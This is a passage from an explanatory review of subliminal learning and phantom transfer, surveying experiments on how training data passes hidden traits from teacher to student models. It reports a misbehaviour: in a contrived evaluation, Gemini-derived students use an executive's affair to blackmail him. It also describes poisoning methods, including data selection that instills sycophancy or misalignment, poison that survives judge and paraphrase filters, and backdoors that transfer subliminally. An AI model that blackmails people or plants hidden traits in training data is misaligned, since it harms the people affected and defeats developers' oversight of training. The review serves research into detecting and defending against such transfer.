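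Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) used the teacher to select training data rather than write it. Their method, Logit-Linear Selection, starts with existing pairs of answers for preference tuning. It measures how strongly the teacher favours the better answer in each pair, with and without a system prompt that induces the trait, and keeps the pair if the prompt strengthens that preference. Hu and colleagues used this method on the public dataset Tulu 2.5 to select subsets that made students sycophantic or misaligned. Students built on other models also acquired the traits.

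Every pair in such a subset is an ordinary example that someone else wrote, and the trait comes from the choice of pairs. Developers often use models to score and select training data, as Olmo's developers did for some stages. A scoring model with an unnoticed bias could accidentally select data that instills a trait, as Aden-Ali's team did deliberately, though these experiments do not show how strong the bias would have to be.

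In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt gave the teacher its trait with a steering vector, which they trained to make the biased answer as likely as possible. Traits passed to the student more consistently this way than with a system prompt.

### When the effect is weak or absent

Many of the failures involve the way the student trains. With LoRA, each of the student's weight matrices has the form

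*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*.

*W*₀ is the original matrix, *B* and *A* are the two thin matrices that training changes, *r* is the rank, which limits how complex the addition can be, and α scales the addition's size. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran about 10,000 experiments, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B, and found that transfer rises and then falls as the rank increases. The original model named the cat in 9.5% of answers, compared with 39.0% after training at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128. The rate for owls rose from 1.3% in the original model to a peak of 21.4% at rank 64. Cloud and colleagues had found only four animals for which the preference transferred in this model, but they had tried only rank 8. Higher ranks added several more, though the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

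The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Blank and colleagues found the same in Qwen, Llama and OLMo. When they replaced the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector, they saw some transfer under full fine-tuning, but it was weaker than with LoRA. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the effect, though a strong enough signal can still transfer.

The student's own system prompt matters just as much. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt during both training and testing raised the rate for wolves from 20.8% to 65.6%, but lowered the rate for cats from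 39.0% to 0.7%.

Some traits fail to transfer in most conditions. Of the 16 animals that Blank and colleagues tried on Qwen, preferences for the raccoon, rabbit, giraffe and frog did not transfer, and a steering vector also failed to make the model prefer these animals. Transfer also varies by model. Nief's team saw almost none in Llama-3.1-8B, and Yanagisawa's team found a rise of only 0.8 points in an earlier Llama model, although Blank's team did get preferences for some animals to transfer in Llama.

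Longer training does not reliably strengthen the transfer of a trait. Blank and colleagues obtained weaker results on Qwen after ten passes through the data than after two, except that a love of peacocks appeared only in the longer run. In Yanagisawa's experiments, the probability of the trait often jumped early in training and then fell back, so testing only the final checkpoint would have missed the jump.

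Data can carry a teacher's trait even when a student trained on it does not acquire the trait. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of numbers, and recovered prompts naming the teacher's favorite animal even from datasets that had no effect on students trained the usual way. Subliminal learning grew stronger when they either added tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the student's embeddings, which convert tokens into vectors. Some models that had shown no sign of subliminal learning then acquired the trait. Whether a dataset is harmless may therefore depend on how the student is trained.

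### The disagreement over the optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the error, into weight updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same step size for every weight, while adaptive optimisers such as Adam adjust the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients.

Blank and colleagues found that a preference for cats passed to Qwen students under Adam but not under plain SGD. The difference remained after they tuned the learning rates so that both methods fitted the numbers about equally well, so SGD didn't block the transfer simply by failing to learn the task. They attribute the difference to a few weights with very large gradients, which drown out the faint signal of the trait. When they froze those weights and trained all the others with a single step size, the preference transferred.

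Nief and colleagues reached the opposite result with the same base model. Traits transferred about as well with SGD and Muon, a newer optimiser, as with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Blank's team tried to reproduce the SGD result with Nief's settings and could not. In the original paper, Cloud and colleagues had also found subliminal learning after a single step of plain SGD, in a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

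Subliminal learning can occur without adaptive optimisers in some networks. Whether it can in language models is still unknown, since both teams used Qwen2.5-7B and neither has identified why their results differ. The answer matters more for explaining the effect than for judging the risk, because developers normally train language models with adaptive optimisers.

### Phantom transfer between unrelated models

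The finding that number sequences pass on a trait only to models closely related to the teacher also has exceptions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test with one million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, a hundred times as many as Blank's team used. A Llama student went from naming the cat in none of 1,000 answers to naming it in a few percent. Qwen students trained on the same data named it in 57% to 80%. Each setting had only one run, but smaller tests with two runs showed the same gap. Number sequences thus seem to pass on the trait weakly between model families and much more strongly within the same model.

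In the post *subliminal learning across models*, Draganov and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 12B to love Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan, and had it answer Alpaca prompts concisely. They removed explicit and implicit references to each target with about a hundred search patterns. A judge model that knew the target and the method then scored each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer it flagged even once. Students from the Qwen and OLMo families trained on the answers that were left still developed the preference.

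Readers of the post objected that the filters had left ordinary associations in the data, such as the one between tweed and the UK, where it is more popular than elsewhere. Every model's pretraining text contains such links, so one would expect them to work across model families. That mechanism would differ from subliminal learning, in which the link may exist only inside one model. Another reader proposed calling the effect "subtle generalization". The team had conceded that the attack "isn't strictly subliminal", because the New York data contained repeated recommendations of public transport and the Stalin data were full of "forging ahead".

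The team's paper, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), extends the experiment to more students and tests the objection with stronger filters. One filter used a fully informed judge, and another had a different model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, trained on Gemma's data, named the target when asked about its favourites. For comparison, the first column gives the results after the researchers deleted a random tenth of the data.

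| Target | Random tenth deleted | Informed judge | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Students that trained on concise answers from a neutral teacher almost never named the targets. The effect therefore does not depend only on the few answers that a judge can recognise, or only on the teacher's exact words. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* acknowledges that this leaves the poison unidentified.

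These results answer a narrow version of the objection, that a few suspicious answers cause the whole effect. They do not rule out many weak associations spread across the dataset. Jürß and Liò found evidence of such associations. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the embedding of a neutral model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then looked up the 20 terms closest to this average in a large vocabulary. When the neutral model was a copy of the teacher, the list included a term related to the hidden topic for 97% of the datasets, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. Without such a copy, the detection rate fell to 57% and the false-alarm rate was 11%.

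For pro-UK data written by GPT-4.1, the closest words in one test included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum". A dataset can sound British on average even if no single answer mentions Britain. A judge that reads one answer at a time is unlikely to notice this, and paraphrasing may keep enough of the content and tone to preserve the pattern.

The effect of prompt type also fits this account. When Draganov's team trained Gemma on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the model named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts, it did so less than 20% of the time. A story gives the teacher many more choices of wording and subject than an arithmetic problem does. Mixing in biased answers to closed questions made the open-ended data more effective than mixing in clean answers did, which is harder to explain. A reader suggested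 that the biased answers had no effect themselves, while the clean ones pushed the model back towards neutrality.

Phantom transfer is therefore probably closer to ordinary copying than to subliminal learning, with the copied signal spread too thinly to see in any one example. The evidence is still indirect, because the embeddings reveal a topic but not the attitude towards it, and nobody has yet removed the suspected associations and shown that the effect goes away.

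### How far the results apply to real training

Most of these teachers have a trait because a system prompt tells them to express it in everything they write. A trait acquired through training may be weaker or appear only in some situations. Blank and colleagues gave one teacher a preference for cats by fine-tuning it on 400 questions and answers. Its students named the cat in 19.2% of answers after nine passes through the data, while students of a prompted teacher did so in 67.7% after two passes.

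The datasets are also unusually pure, since every example normally comes from the biased teacher, whereas a developer may combine answers from several models and people. For phantom transfer, the biased share of the data mattered more than the number of biased examples. Mixing 2,000 biased answers with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Adding other sources should therefore reduce the transfer, but less so when one or two teachers write most of the answers, as they did for Olmo 3.

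The failures to transfer traits under full fine-tuning are reassuring for developers that update all of a model's weights. They are less reassuring for the many customers who adapt models with LoRA, or through commercial services that do not disclose what kind of fine-tuning they use. One such service, OpenAI's, produced some of the strongest effects on record.

The dependence on the system prompt may offer less protection than it seems to. Chat models wrap every conversation in the same formatting markers, and Nief and colleagues found that these markers alone can trigger a trait when training and testing both use an empty system prompt. A deployed assistant always runs with its usual markers, and often with its usual prompt. An auditor who tests it under a different prompt may miss a trait that its users encounter.

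Shared initialisation is a realistic condition, since developers now combine specialist models that have it. A student trained to match a specialist's token probabilities also receives more information than one trained only on sampled answers. Yanagisawa and colleagues note that earlier work also found subliminal learning when students were trained on token probabilities. However, nearly all the measurements above come from students trained only on the teacher's text.

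## Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues supported their experiments with a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. When such a student takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, its weights move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the training inputs are about. The theorem does not show which traits will transfer or where in the data the signal lies. Researchers have since proposed more specific explanations of how traits transfer in language models: token entanglement, divergence tokens, log-linearity and steering vector distillation.

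### The argument from shared initialisation

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, written as a list of numbers, and let *d* be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + *d*. The Jacobian *J* is a table with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight increases. Because *d* is small, adding it to the weights changes the outputs by about *Jd*.

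The student starts at θ₀, so *Jd* is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. Gradient descent on the squared gap moves each weight according to how much it helps to close the gap. This amounts to multiplying the gap by *J*ᵀ, which is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. With step size η, the student's weights move by

δ ≈ η *J*ᵀ*Jd*.

To check whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply the matching entries of *d* and δ and add up the results. This sum, the inner product, is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction. Here it is

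*d* · δ ≈ η *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η‖*Jd*‖².

The squared length of *Jd* is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student imitates.

For example, a network with two weights and the output *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ has *J* = (1, 2). If the teacher's first weight rises by 0.3 and its second by 0.1, its output rises by 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.10). The inner product of this change with the teacher's is 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.025, which equals 0.1 × 0.5².

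If the student had started from different weights than the teacher did, the gap between their outputs would come mostly from the different starting points, and training the student to close that gap could move it in any direction relative to *d*.

The proof does not guarantee that a student whose weights move towards the teacher's will also pick up the teacher's behaviour. Suppose the trait in the example is *w*₁ − *w*₂. The teacher's change raises it by 0.2, but the student's step lowers it by 0.05.

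The proof also covers only one small step. In Zhang and Chen's experiments with small networks, students did better at first as their teachers moved further from the starting point, then worse. Far from the start, *J* is no longer the same, and many different weight changes can produce similar outputs.

Student language models usually train on sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs. The argument still holds on average over everything the teacher might write, but a finite dataset adds noise. If the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, it has the same weights as the student, so *d* is zero. The theorem then applies only if some small change in weights would have the same effect as the prompt.

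### From weights to behaviour

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines when a student model picks up its teacher's behaviour. The network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra "ghost" outputs, all computed from the same hidden layer. The teacher trains on digits, with no training target for its ghost outputs. The student never sees a digit and learns only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise.

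The student then classified 75.2% of real digits correctly, compared with 9.5% for a student with a different initialisation, about the same as guessing. A student that updated only the shared layer reached 73.1%, while one that updated only the ghost outputs' own weights stayed at 8.4%, so the skill reached the student through the part of the network that both sets of outputs use.

Li and colleagues also proved that if the teacher takes one gradient step to improve its answer to some input, imitating its ghost outputs cannot, to a first approximation, push a student in the opposite direction on that input. This holds in the two-weight example. If the teacher had trained on the trait *w*₁ − *w*₂ itself, its weights would have changed by something like (0.1, −0.1), and the student's step would have raised the trait by 0.01. The guarantee applies only to what the teacher trained for, so it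 doesn't cover traits that arise as side effects of training for something else, as many unintended traits do.

As training continues, the network's drift and the teacher's other training examples add terms that can outweigh the helpful term at any step. Li and colleagues argue that these terms average out. In their experiment, the student's steps were noisy but kept a positive component in the direction that improves digit recognition.

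Ghost outputs are an artificial channel, and Zhang and Chen tried a more ordinary one. They trained networks on digits and pictures of clothing, then trained a teacher further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the clean network and imitated only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. A narrow standard network acquired the confusion at 41% of the teacher's rate and a simulated quantum network at 95%, while two small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, acquired almost none of it. This order matched the calculated share of the relevant weight change that showed up in the digit outputs, which was about 11% for the narrow network, 73% for the quantum one and almost nothing for the convolutional ones. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to pass on a trait that barely affects the outputs the student imitates.

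### Which tokens carry the signal

Number sequences from a language model (the teacher) with a hidden system prompt contain information about that prompt. Hu and colleagues proved that, given unlimited unfiltered data, no other system prompt predicts the teacher's answers better than the one that produced them. In their animal datasets, Qwen's average prediction error per token fell from 0.523 with no system prompt to 0.410 with the teacher's prompt.

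Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that particular numbers carry the information. A language model's last step turns a vector with a few thousand entries into a score for each token in its vocabulary, which is often more than ten times as large. *Was it owl a dream* explains that the vector is too small for all the scores to be independent, so some unrelated tokens end up with correlated scores. Zur and colleagues call this token entanglement. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of a number such as 087, and vice versa. A teacher that prefers owls would then write 087 slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to say "owl".

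The correlations exist, but subliminal learning does not depend on them. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) removed entangled tokens from the training data, and the preference still transferred. Blank and colleagues point out that entanglement also does not explain why students never name the cat as their least favourite animal. If training simply made the word "cat" more likely, it should appear in answers to that question too.

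Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions at which teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. For instance, a cat-loving and an owl-loving teacher might agree on nearly every digit and comma in a list, but one would write 412 and the other 417. Only a small fraction of positions differ in this way. According to Nief and colleagues, masking these positions so that the student did not train on them eliminated the effect.

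Divergence tokens help explain some otherwise puzzling results. Nief's team found that the random seed used to generate the data affected transfer much more than the seed used in training, as one might expect if a few positions in the data account for most of the transfer. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* uses divergence tokens to explain why new number sequences strengthen transfer more than repeated passes through the same 10,000 sequences, since repetition adds no new divergence tokens. But the post cannot explain why students trained with high-rank LoRA need so much more data than those trained at low rank.

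Neither proposal explains why a preference for cats leads to 412 rather than 417. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link is a meaningful association, such as the one between cats and nine lives, or an accident of one model's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should blur associations learned from text, so transfer should weaken if it depends on them. But noise also creates new accidental links that the teacher and student share.

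Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over ten random seeds. This supports the idea that accidental links carry the trait, and it helps explain why the signal does not affect a different model. The evidence is not conclusive, because noise might also make a model easier to influence in general. Hadley and Gultepe do not claim that accidental links are the only cause.

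### Log-linearity

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, ignore the model's internal workings and consider only the probability of whole answers. For a system prompt *s*, a user's prompt *p* and an answer *r*, they assume that

log Pr(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ φ(*s*) · ψ(*p*, *r*),

where φ turns the system prompt into a list of roughly 10,000 numbers and ψ does the same for the prompt and answer together. In lecture notes of the same title, Syla and Li (2026) report that earlier measurements support this approximation in a range of language models. The structure is absent from untrained networks and emerges during pretraining.

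Adding a system prompt then amounts to moving in a direction *v* = φ(*s*) − φ(no prompt), and

*v* · ψ(*p*, *r*) ≈ log Pr(*r* | *s*, *p*) − log Pr(*r* | *p*).

The right-hand side is positive if the system prompt makes the answer more likely. A teacher prompted to love cats samples its number lists from the probabilities under that prompt, so the right-hand side cannot be negative when averaged over those lists. On average, each list pushes the student very slightly toward loving cats, and fine-tuning adds up these pushes.

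Suppose the lists' scores average 0.01 and typically vary by 0.1 either way. No reader could tell from a single list that the teacher loves cats. But over 10,000 lists the scores add up to about 100, with a random variation of only about 10, because the total grows in proportion to the number of lists while the random variation grows only with its square root.

This account correctly predicted that a trait could come from selecting existing preference pairs, as in Logit-Linear Selection. Aden-Ali's team selected pairs using a system prompt to answer in another language. The selected data were all in English, yet students trained on them began to answer in the other language.

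The theory also assumes that ψ is roughly the same in different models, so data that transfer a trait to one model should transfer it to others. This held for the selected preference pairs but mostly fails for number sequences, perhaps because models represent ordinary prose similarly but arbitrary numbers differently. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that transfer from the selected pairs grows steadily with LoRA rank, whereas transfer from number sequences is strongest at low or middling ranks. Log-linearity therefore explains transfer through ordinary text, including phantom transfer, better than it explains the original experiment.

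### Steering vector distillation

As a language model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Researchers can push the model towards a trait by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to this stream. Blank and colleagues looked inside the models and argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

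They computed both vectors as average differences over a set of number prompts *x*:

*v*(teacher) = average of [*h*(trait prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*)]

*v*(student) = average of [*h*′(neutral prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*)]

Here *h* is the original model's residual stream at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and *h*′ is the trained student's. The teacher's vector measures the change caused by the prompt, and the student's vector measures the change caused by training. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's. In a student of a neutral teacher, the alignment stayed at about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

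Alignment alone does not show that the vector causes the preference, so the team added and removed both vectors. They did this with teachers whose preference for cats came from a prompt and with one whose preference came from fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while it writes the numbers | Almost no transfer | No transfer |
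| Replace the teacher's trait with its vector | Clear transfer | About 50% of the preference |
| Cancel the student's vector after training | Over half of the preference disappears | Over 80% disappears |
| Add the student's vector to the original model | Clear increase in the preference | About 58% of the preference |

The results were similar when the teacher wrote code or paraphrases instead of numbers, and with five other LoRA settings. Nief's team found independent support in the student's weights. At LoRA ranks below 64, the most important direction in the weight change was enough to reproduce most of the effect.

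Nief and colleagues also found that when every training example included Qwen's default system prompt, most of the effect came from how LoRA changed the student's processing of the word "Qwen" in that prompt. Switching off the LoRA weights at that word alone largely removed the preference. This explains much of the sensitivity to system prompts, since a different prompt lacks the word that triggers the change.

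In Blank's account, adding a vector for cats to a model's residual stream makes the model talk about cats and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the talk of cats from the data but leaves the shifted numbers. The easiest way for the student model to predict those numbers is to learn the vector, so it also acquires a love of cats.

Adding the teacher's vector to the original model reduced its prediction error on the teacher's numbers by 0.045 per token, from 0.727 to 0.682. Putting the full system prompt back would have reduced it by 0.141, so the vector accounts for about a third of the prompt's effect on the numbers.

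If the account is right, students should learn any steering vector, even a meaningless one. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random directions, and the students learned those directions but showed no resulting trait. Vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang, which affected the teachers only weakly, also changed the students' activations without changing how the students spoke.

#### Which traits the vector can carry

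This suggests that a trait transfers if its vector can change the model's behaviour. For each of 16 animals, the team measured how often Qwen named the animal when they added the teacher's vector directly, and how often a student named it after training on that teacher's numbers. The correlation between the two rates was 0.752, and tests on Llama and OLMo showed the same pattern. The sample is small, but this is the only one of the explanations with a measured predictor of which traits will transfer.

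#### Why the vector does not work in another model

To explain why number sequences fail between models, Blank and colleagues computed vectors for four animals and six emotions in both Qwen and OLMo. They then measured whether steering a model with its own vector helped it to predict text that one of the two models had written under the matching prompt:

loss reduction = (loss without steering − loss with steering) / loss without steering.

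Steering reliably helped a model predict its own text. But when OLMo predicted Qwen's numbers, steering it towards the trait increased the loss. Training reduces loss, and learning to love cats would not reduce an OLMo student's loss on Qwen's numbers. Steering also helped the chat and reasoning versions of OLMo predict each other's numbers, although less than it helped each predict its own. This suggests that traits could pass between models that developers have trained differently from a common ancestor.

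#### Why the optimiser may matter

The student still has to learn the vector from a faint signal. Blank and colleagues compared gradients on the cat-loving teacher's numbers with gradients on neutral ones, and found a small but consistent push along the teacher's vector. If one weight has a gradient of 100 that is unrelated to cats, and another has a gradient of 0.1 that is related to them, plain SGD moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second. A step size that is safe for the first therefore leaves the second almost unchanged. Adam moves both weights by similar amounts.

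This explanation fits poorly with the theorem, which covers plain gradient descent, the method that failed in Blank's experiments. The guarantee doesn't extend to Adam, which worked, because Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so the inner product with *d* may not be positive. The results don't contradict the theorem, which gives the direction of the step but not its size. However, Blank and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled explanation for why separate scaling is necessary, and Nief's team disputes that it is, because they saw transfer with plain SGD.

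#### How much the vector leaves unexplained

Blank and colleagues do not claim that steering vectors explain all of subliminal learning. In Qwen, adding the student's vector to the original model does not produce the full preference for cats, and removing it from the student does not eliminate that preference. Steering vectors also do not explain the digit experiments. When the team let a digit-recognising student change only its bias terms, the nearest equivalent of adding a fixed vector, its accuracy stayed close to chance.

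Hadley and Gultepe disagree about prompted teachers in particular. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B students on numbers from teachers with either a system prompt or a steering vector. Students of the steered teacher added almost the same vector at the same layer, but students of the prompted teacher showed no such match, even though they acquired the preference at least as strongly. They also tried to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, but this failed.

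Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe compared both students with a vector made from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift that the system prompt itself caused on number prompts. A student could match one and not the other. However, this does not explain why training a vector directly failed. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the signal is simple. They trained Qwen students to match a cat-loving teacher's internal state on a few randomly chosen coordinates out of 3,584. With two to five coordinates, the students named the cat in 50% to 63% of answers, compared with about 3% for the original model. But these students were trained on the teacher's activations, which contain far more information than its text.

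### Which traits should pass

The explanations predict that a trait will pass through unrelated data most easily when the model already represents it strongly and when it affects the teacher even during unrelated work. A love of cats from a system prompt meets the second condition, but a habit that appears only in certain situations might not. If a teacher flatters people who show it their essays, but the habit doesn't change its maths solutions at all, then *Jd* is zero for those solutions and a student trained on them won't pick up the habit. The flattery in the invented maths case could therefore have passed subliminally only if it slightly altered how the teacher wrote its solutions.

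Related traits should transfer together, because a vector that makes a model prefer one thing probably also makes it prefer similar things. This would explain why the spillover in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* falls into clusters of similar traits.

If the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's, the traits most likely to pass are those that show in ordinary wording, such as a manner of speaking or a political sympathy. A preference that shows only in the choice of numbers should rarely transfer.

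Conditional traits are the hardest to predict. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that other researchers have found that backdoors can pass subliminally, even though a single constant vector should carry them poorly. A trait that fails the steering test may therefore still transfer by some other route.

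## Experiments with ordinary distillation

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted a trait in the teacher, but real models have traits that nobody planted. Developers also train models on answers from models in other families, whereas number sequences rarely passed traits between families.

Experiments published between June and November 2026 tested distillation under these more ordinary conditions. Google DeepMind found that a student can acquire some of Gemini's traits through distillation, and two individual researchers got similar results with open models. CTGT, a company with a commercial interest in the result, trained a student that did not acquire its teacher's political censorship. CTGT published its study on its own website, and the others are informal blog posts.

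### Three traits of Gemini

Google DeepMind's researchers studied three hereditary traits of Gemini 3 Flash: date confusion and negative emotion under repeated criticism, both described earlier, and blackmail. In the blackmail test, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair, and an autorater counts the rollouts in which the model uses the affair as a threat. The team calls the scenario highly contrived, so the blackmail rate does not indicate how Gemini would behave in a real office. But the rate differs greatly between models, which makes it useful for tracing where a trait came from.

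SFT alone is enough to give Gemini these traits. The team had found that deleting the SFT examples that show the traits works surprisingly poorly as a remedy, and wanted to know why.

#### Post-training diffing

The team compared Gemini 3 Flash's training pipeline, which produces the traits, with Olmo 3's, which does not. The pipelines use different base models, prompts and answers for the model to imitate. The team's method, called post-training diffing, is to build hybrids of the two pipelines and check which ones still produce the traits.

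The main experiment varied only the source of the answers used for training. Every student was the pretraining-only version of Gemini 3 Flash, and all were trained on the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from Olmo's SFT data. One student trained on the answers that Olmo had learned from. Others trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro or from one of two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

A trait that appears when the student is trained on Gemini's answers but not when it is trained on Olmo's must come from the answers, because nothing else differs. If the student had shown a trait regardless of which model wrote the answers, the cause would have to be Gemini's pretraining, or prompts that left the student free to rely on that pretraining.

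A more common way to trace a behaviour to its source is training data attribution, which estimates how the model would change without a few of its training examples. It suits behaviours that depend on a few examples. But if any 1,000 of the 10,000 answers were enough to teach a habit, removing 50 would change nothing, so no single answer would seem to matter. Post-training diffing lets researchers replace any share of the answers, even all of them, while keeping the prompts and dataset size the same.

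#### What changed with the teacher

The student showed date confusion and blackmail after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on Olmo's. When Kimi or GLM was the teacher, the student's scores on both traits also moved towards the teacher's. However, the student doubted the date less often than its teachers did and blackmailed more often.

The choice of teacher affected how often the student acted on an opportunity for blackmail, and not just how often it noticed one. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, but was the least likely to act on it once it had. Olmo's reasoning almost never mentions the opportunity, so Olmo itself probably avoids blackmail only because it fails to notice.

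Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and then stayed at about the same level regardless of which model wrote the answers. Either some of Gemini's prompts draw out frustrated answers that the student learns from, or Olmo's prompts provide little training in how to respond to repeated criticism. Pretraining also seems to matter, since Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's did after both were trained on the same data.

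### Swapping answers compared with deleting prompts

To find out which of Gemini's answers pass on the traits, the team first mixed them at random with Olmo's. Date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share of the answers. A given rate of blackmail took fewer of Gemini's answers than a linear relationship would imply, though the blackmail measurements were noisier.

The team then had an autorater pick out groups of prompts that might matter, such as the 734 for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For most groups it trained four students, deleting the group or changing who answered it. These are the results for the date group, along with those for the two unmixed datasets:

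| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Olmo | Olmo | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo | No |
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |

Replacing 7% of the answers removed the trait, but deleting those same answers had almost no effect. The same was true for blackmail with the 540 prompts, about 5% of the total, for which either answer involved role-play.

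A swap replaces Gemini's answers with others. Deletion only removes them, and it failed, so much of the swap's effect must come from the replacement answers. After a deletion, the student has no example of how to treat a date, but it can still generalise from thousands of Gemini's other answers. Google DeepMind's explanation is that neighbouring behaviour fills the gap. Date confusion comes most strongly from the date prompts, but it fits the rest of Gemini's answers well enough to return without them.

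The team's interpretation of the blackmail is that Gemini readily plays roles, and that a student that learns to do so will also play a blackmailer. A developer searching the data for threats would probably not have thought to delete or replace role-play.

The evidence that role-play causes blackmail is weaker than the evidence about dates. No other group of prompts changed date confusion more than its size would predict, but almost every group affected blackmail. One group had only 89 prompts, all from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, for which at least one of the two answers was a refusal. Adding Gemini's answers to these prompts to a dataset of Olmo's answers increased blackmail, even though they made up less than 1% of the data. Role-play may therefore be only one of several ways this trait enters the data.

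### Why deletion fails

Google DeepMind's researchers started with seven explanations for why deletion failed. Two of them involve personas. In this view, pretraining text exposes a model to many characters, and post-training selects the one that best fits the examples. The student then takes on the whole character, including habits that the examples don't show.

| Explanation | Why the trait survives deletion | What the experiments suggest |
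|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Milder examples of the trait escape the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated answers carry the trait between models with the same starting weights | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
| Persona learned in pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and behaves as Gemini does in its pretraining text | Less likely in its simplest form, because the three traits behaved differently |
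| Persona inferred in post-training | The remaining answers still suggest a character that has the trait | Still possible |
| Unspecified behaviour | The prompts do not cover the situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts have odd effects even with good answers | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |
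| Trait fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would bring out the trait | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail, because Olmo's answers removed them |

The student's scores also followed those of Kimi and GLM, which other companies trained. This strengthens the case against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models come from the same developer and may have more in common than their separate starting weights suggest. The result does not rule out phantom transfer, which would be hard to tell apart from simple generalisation.

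The team considers the steady effect of random mixing mild evidence for a persona, because it suggests that each additional answer from Gemini increases some continuous quantity a little. But many slightly confused answers would produce the same steady rise. The experiments therefore show that the answers pass on date confusion and blackmail, but not which property of the answers is responsible.

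### A replication with open models

In July 2026 an independent researcher tried the same approach on models that anyone can download, again using prompts from Olmo's SFT data, this time 20,000. Each student trained with LoRA for one pass through a teacher's answers, at what the researcher calls a high learning rate. Teacher and student always came from different model families, which largely rules out subliminal learning. For the first trait below, generating the answers cost about $3 and training a student about $30, not counting filtering.

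#### Negative emotion from Gemma to Qwen

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, expresses a lot of negative emotion when a user keeps rejecting its answers. A researcher took training examples generated by Gemma, deleted every one in which an autorater found any negative emotion, and trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the rest. In one test, this student wrote, "My mind is going around the drain," and it still expressed more negative emotion than a student trained on a Llama model's answers.

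The trait was much milder in the student than in Gemma. The autorater picked the most negative passage in each reply and rated it from 0 to 10, and the filtered student averaged 0.68. Most of its negative replies scored between 1 and 4.

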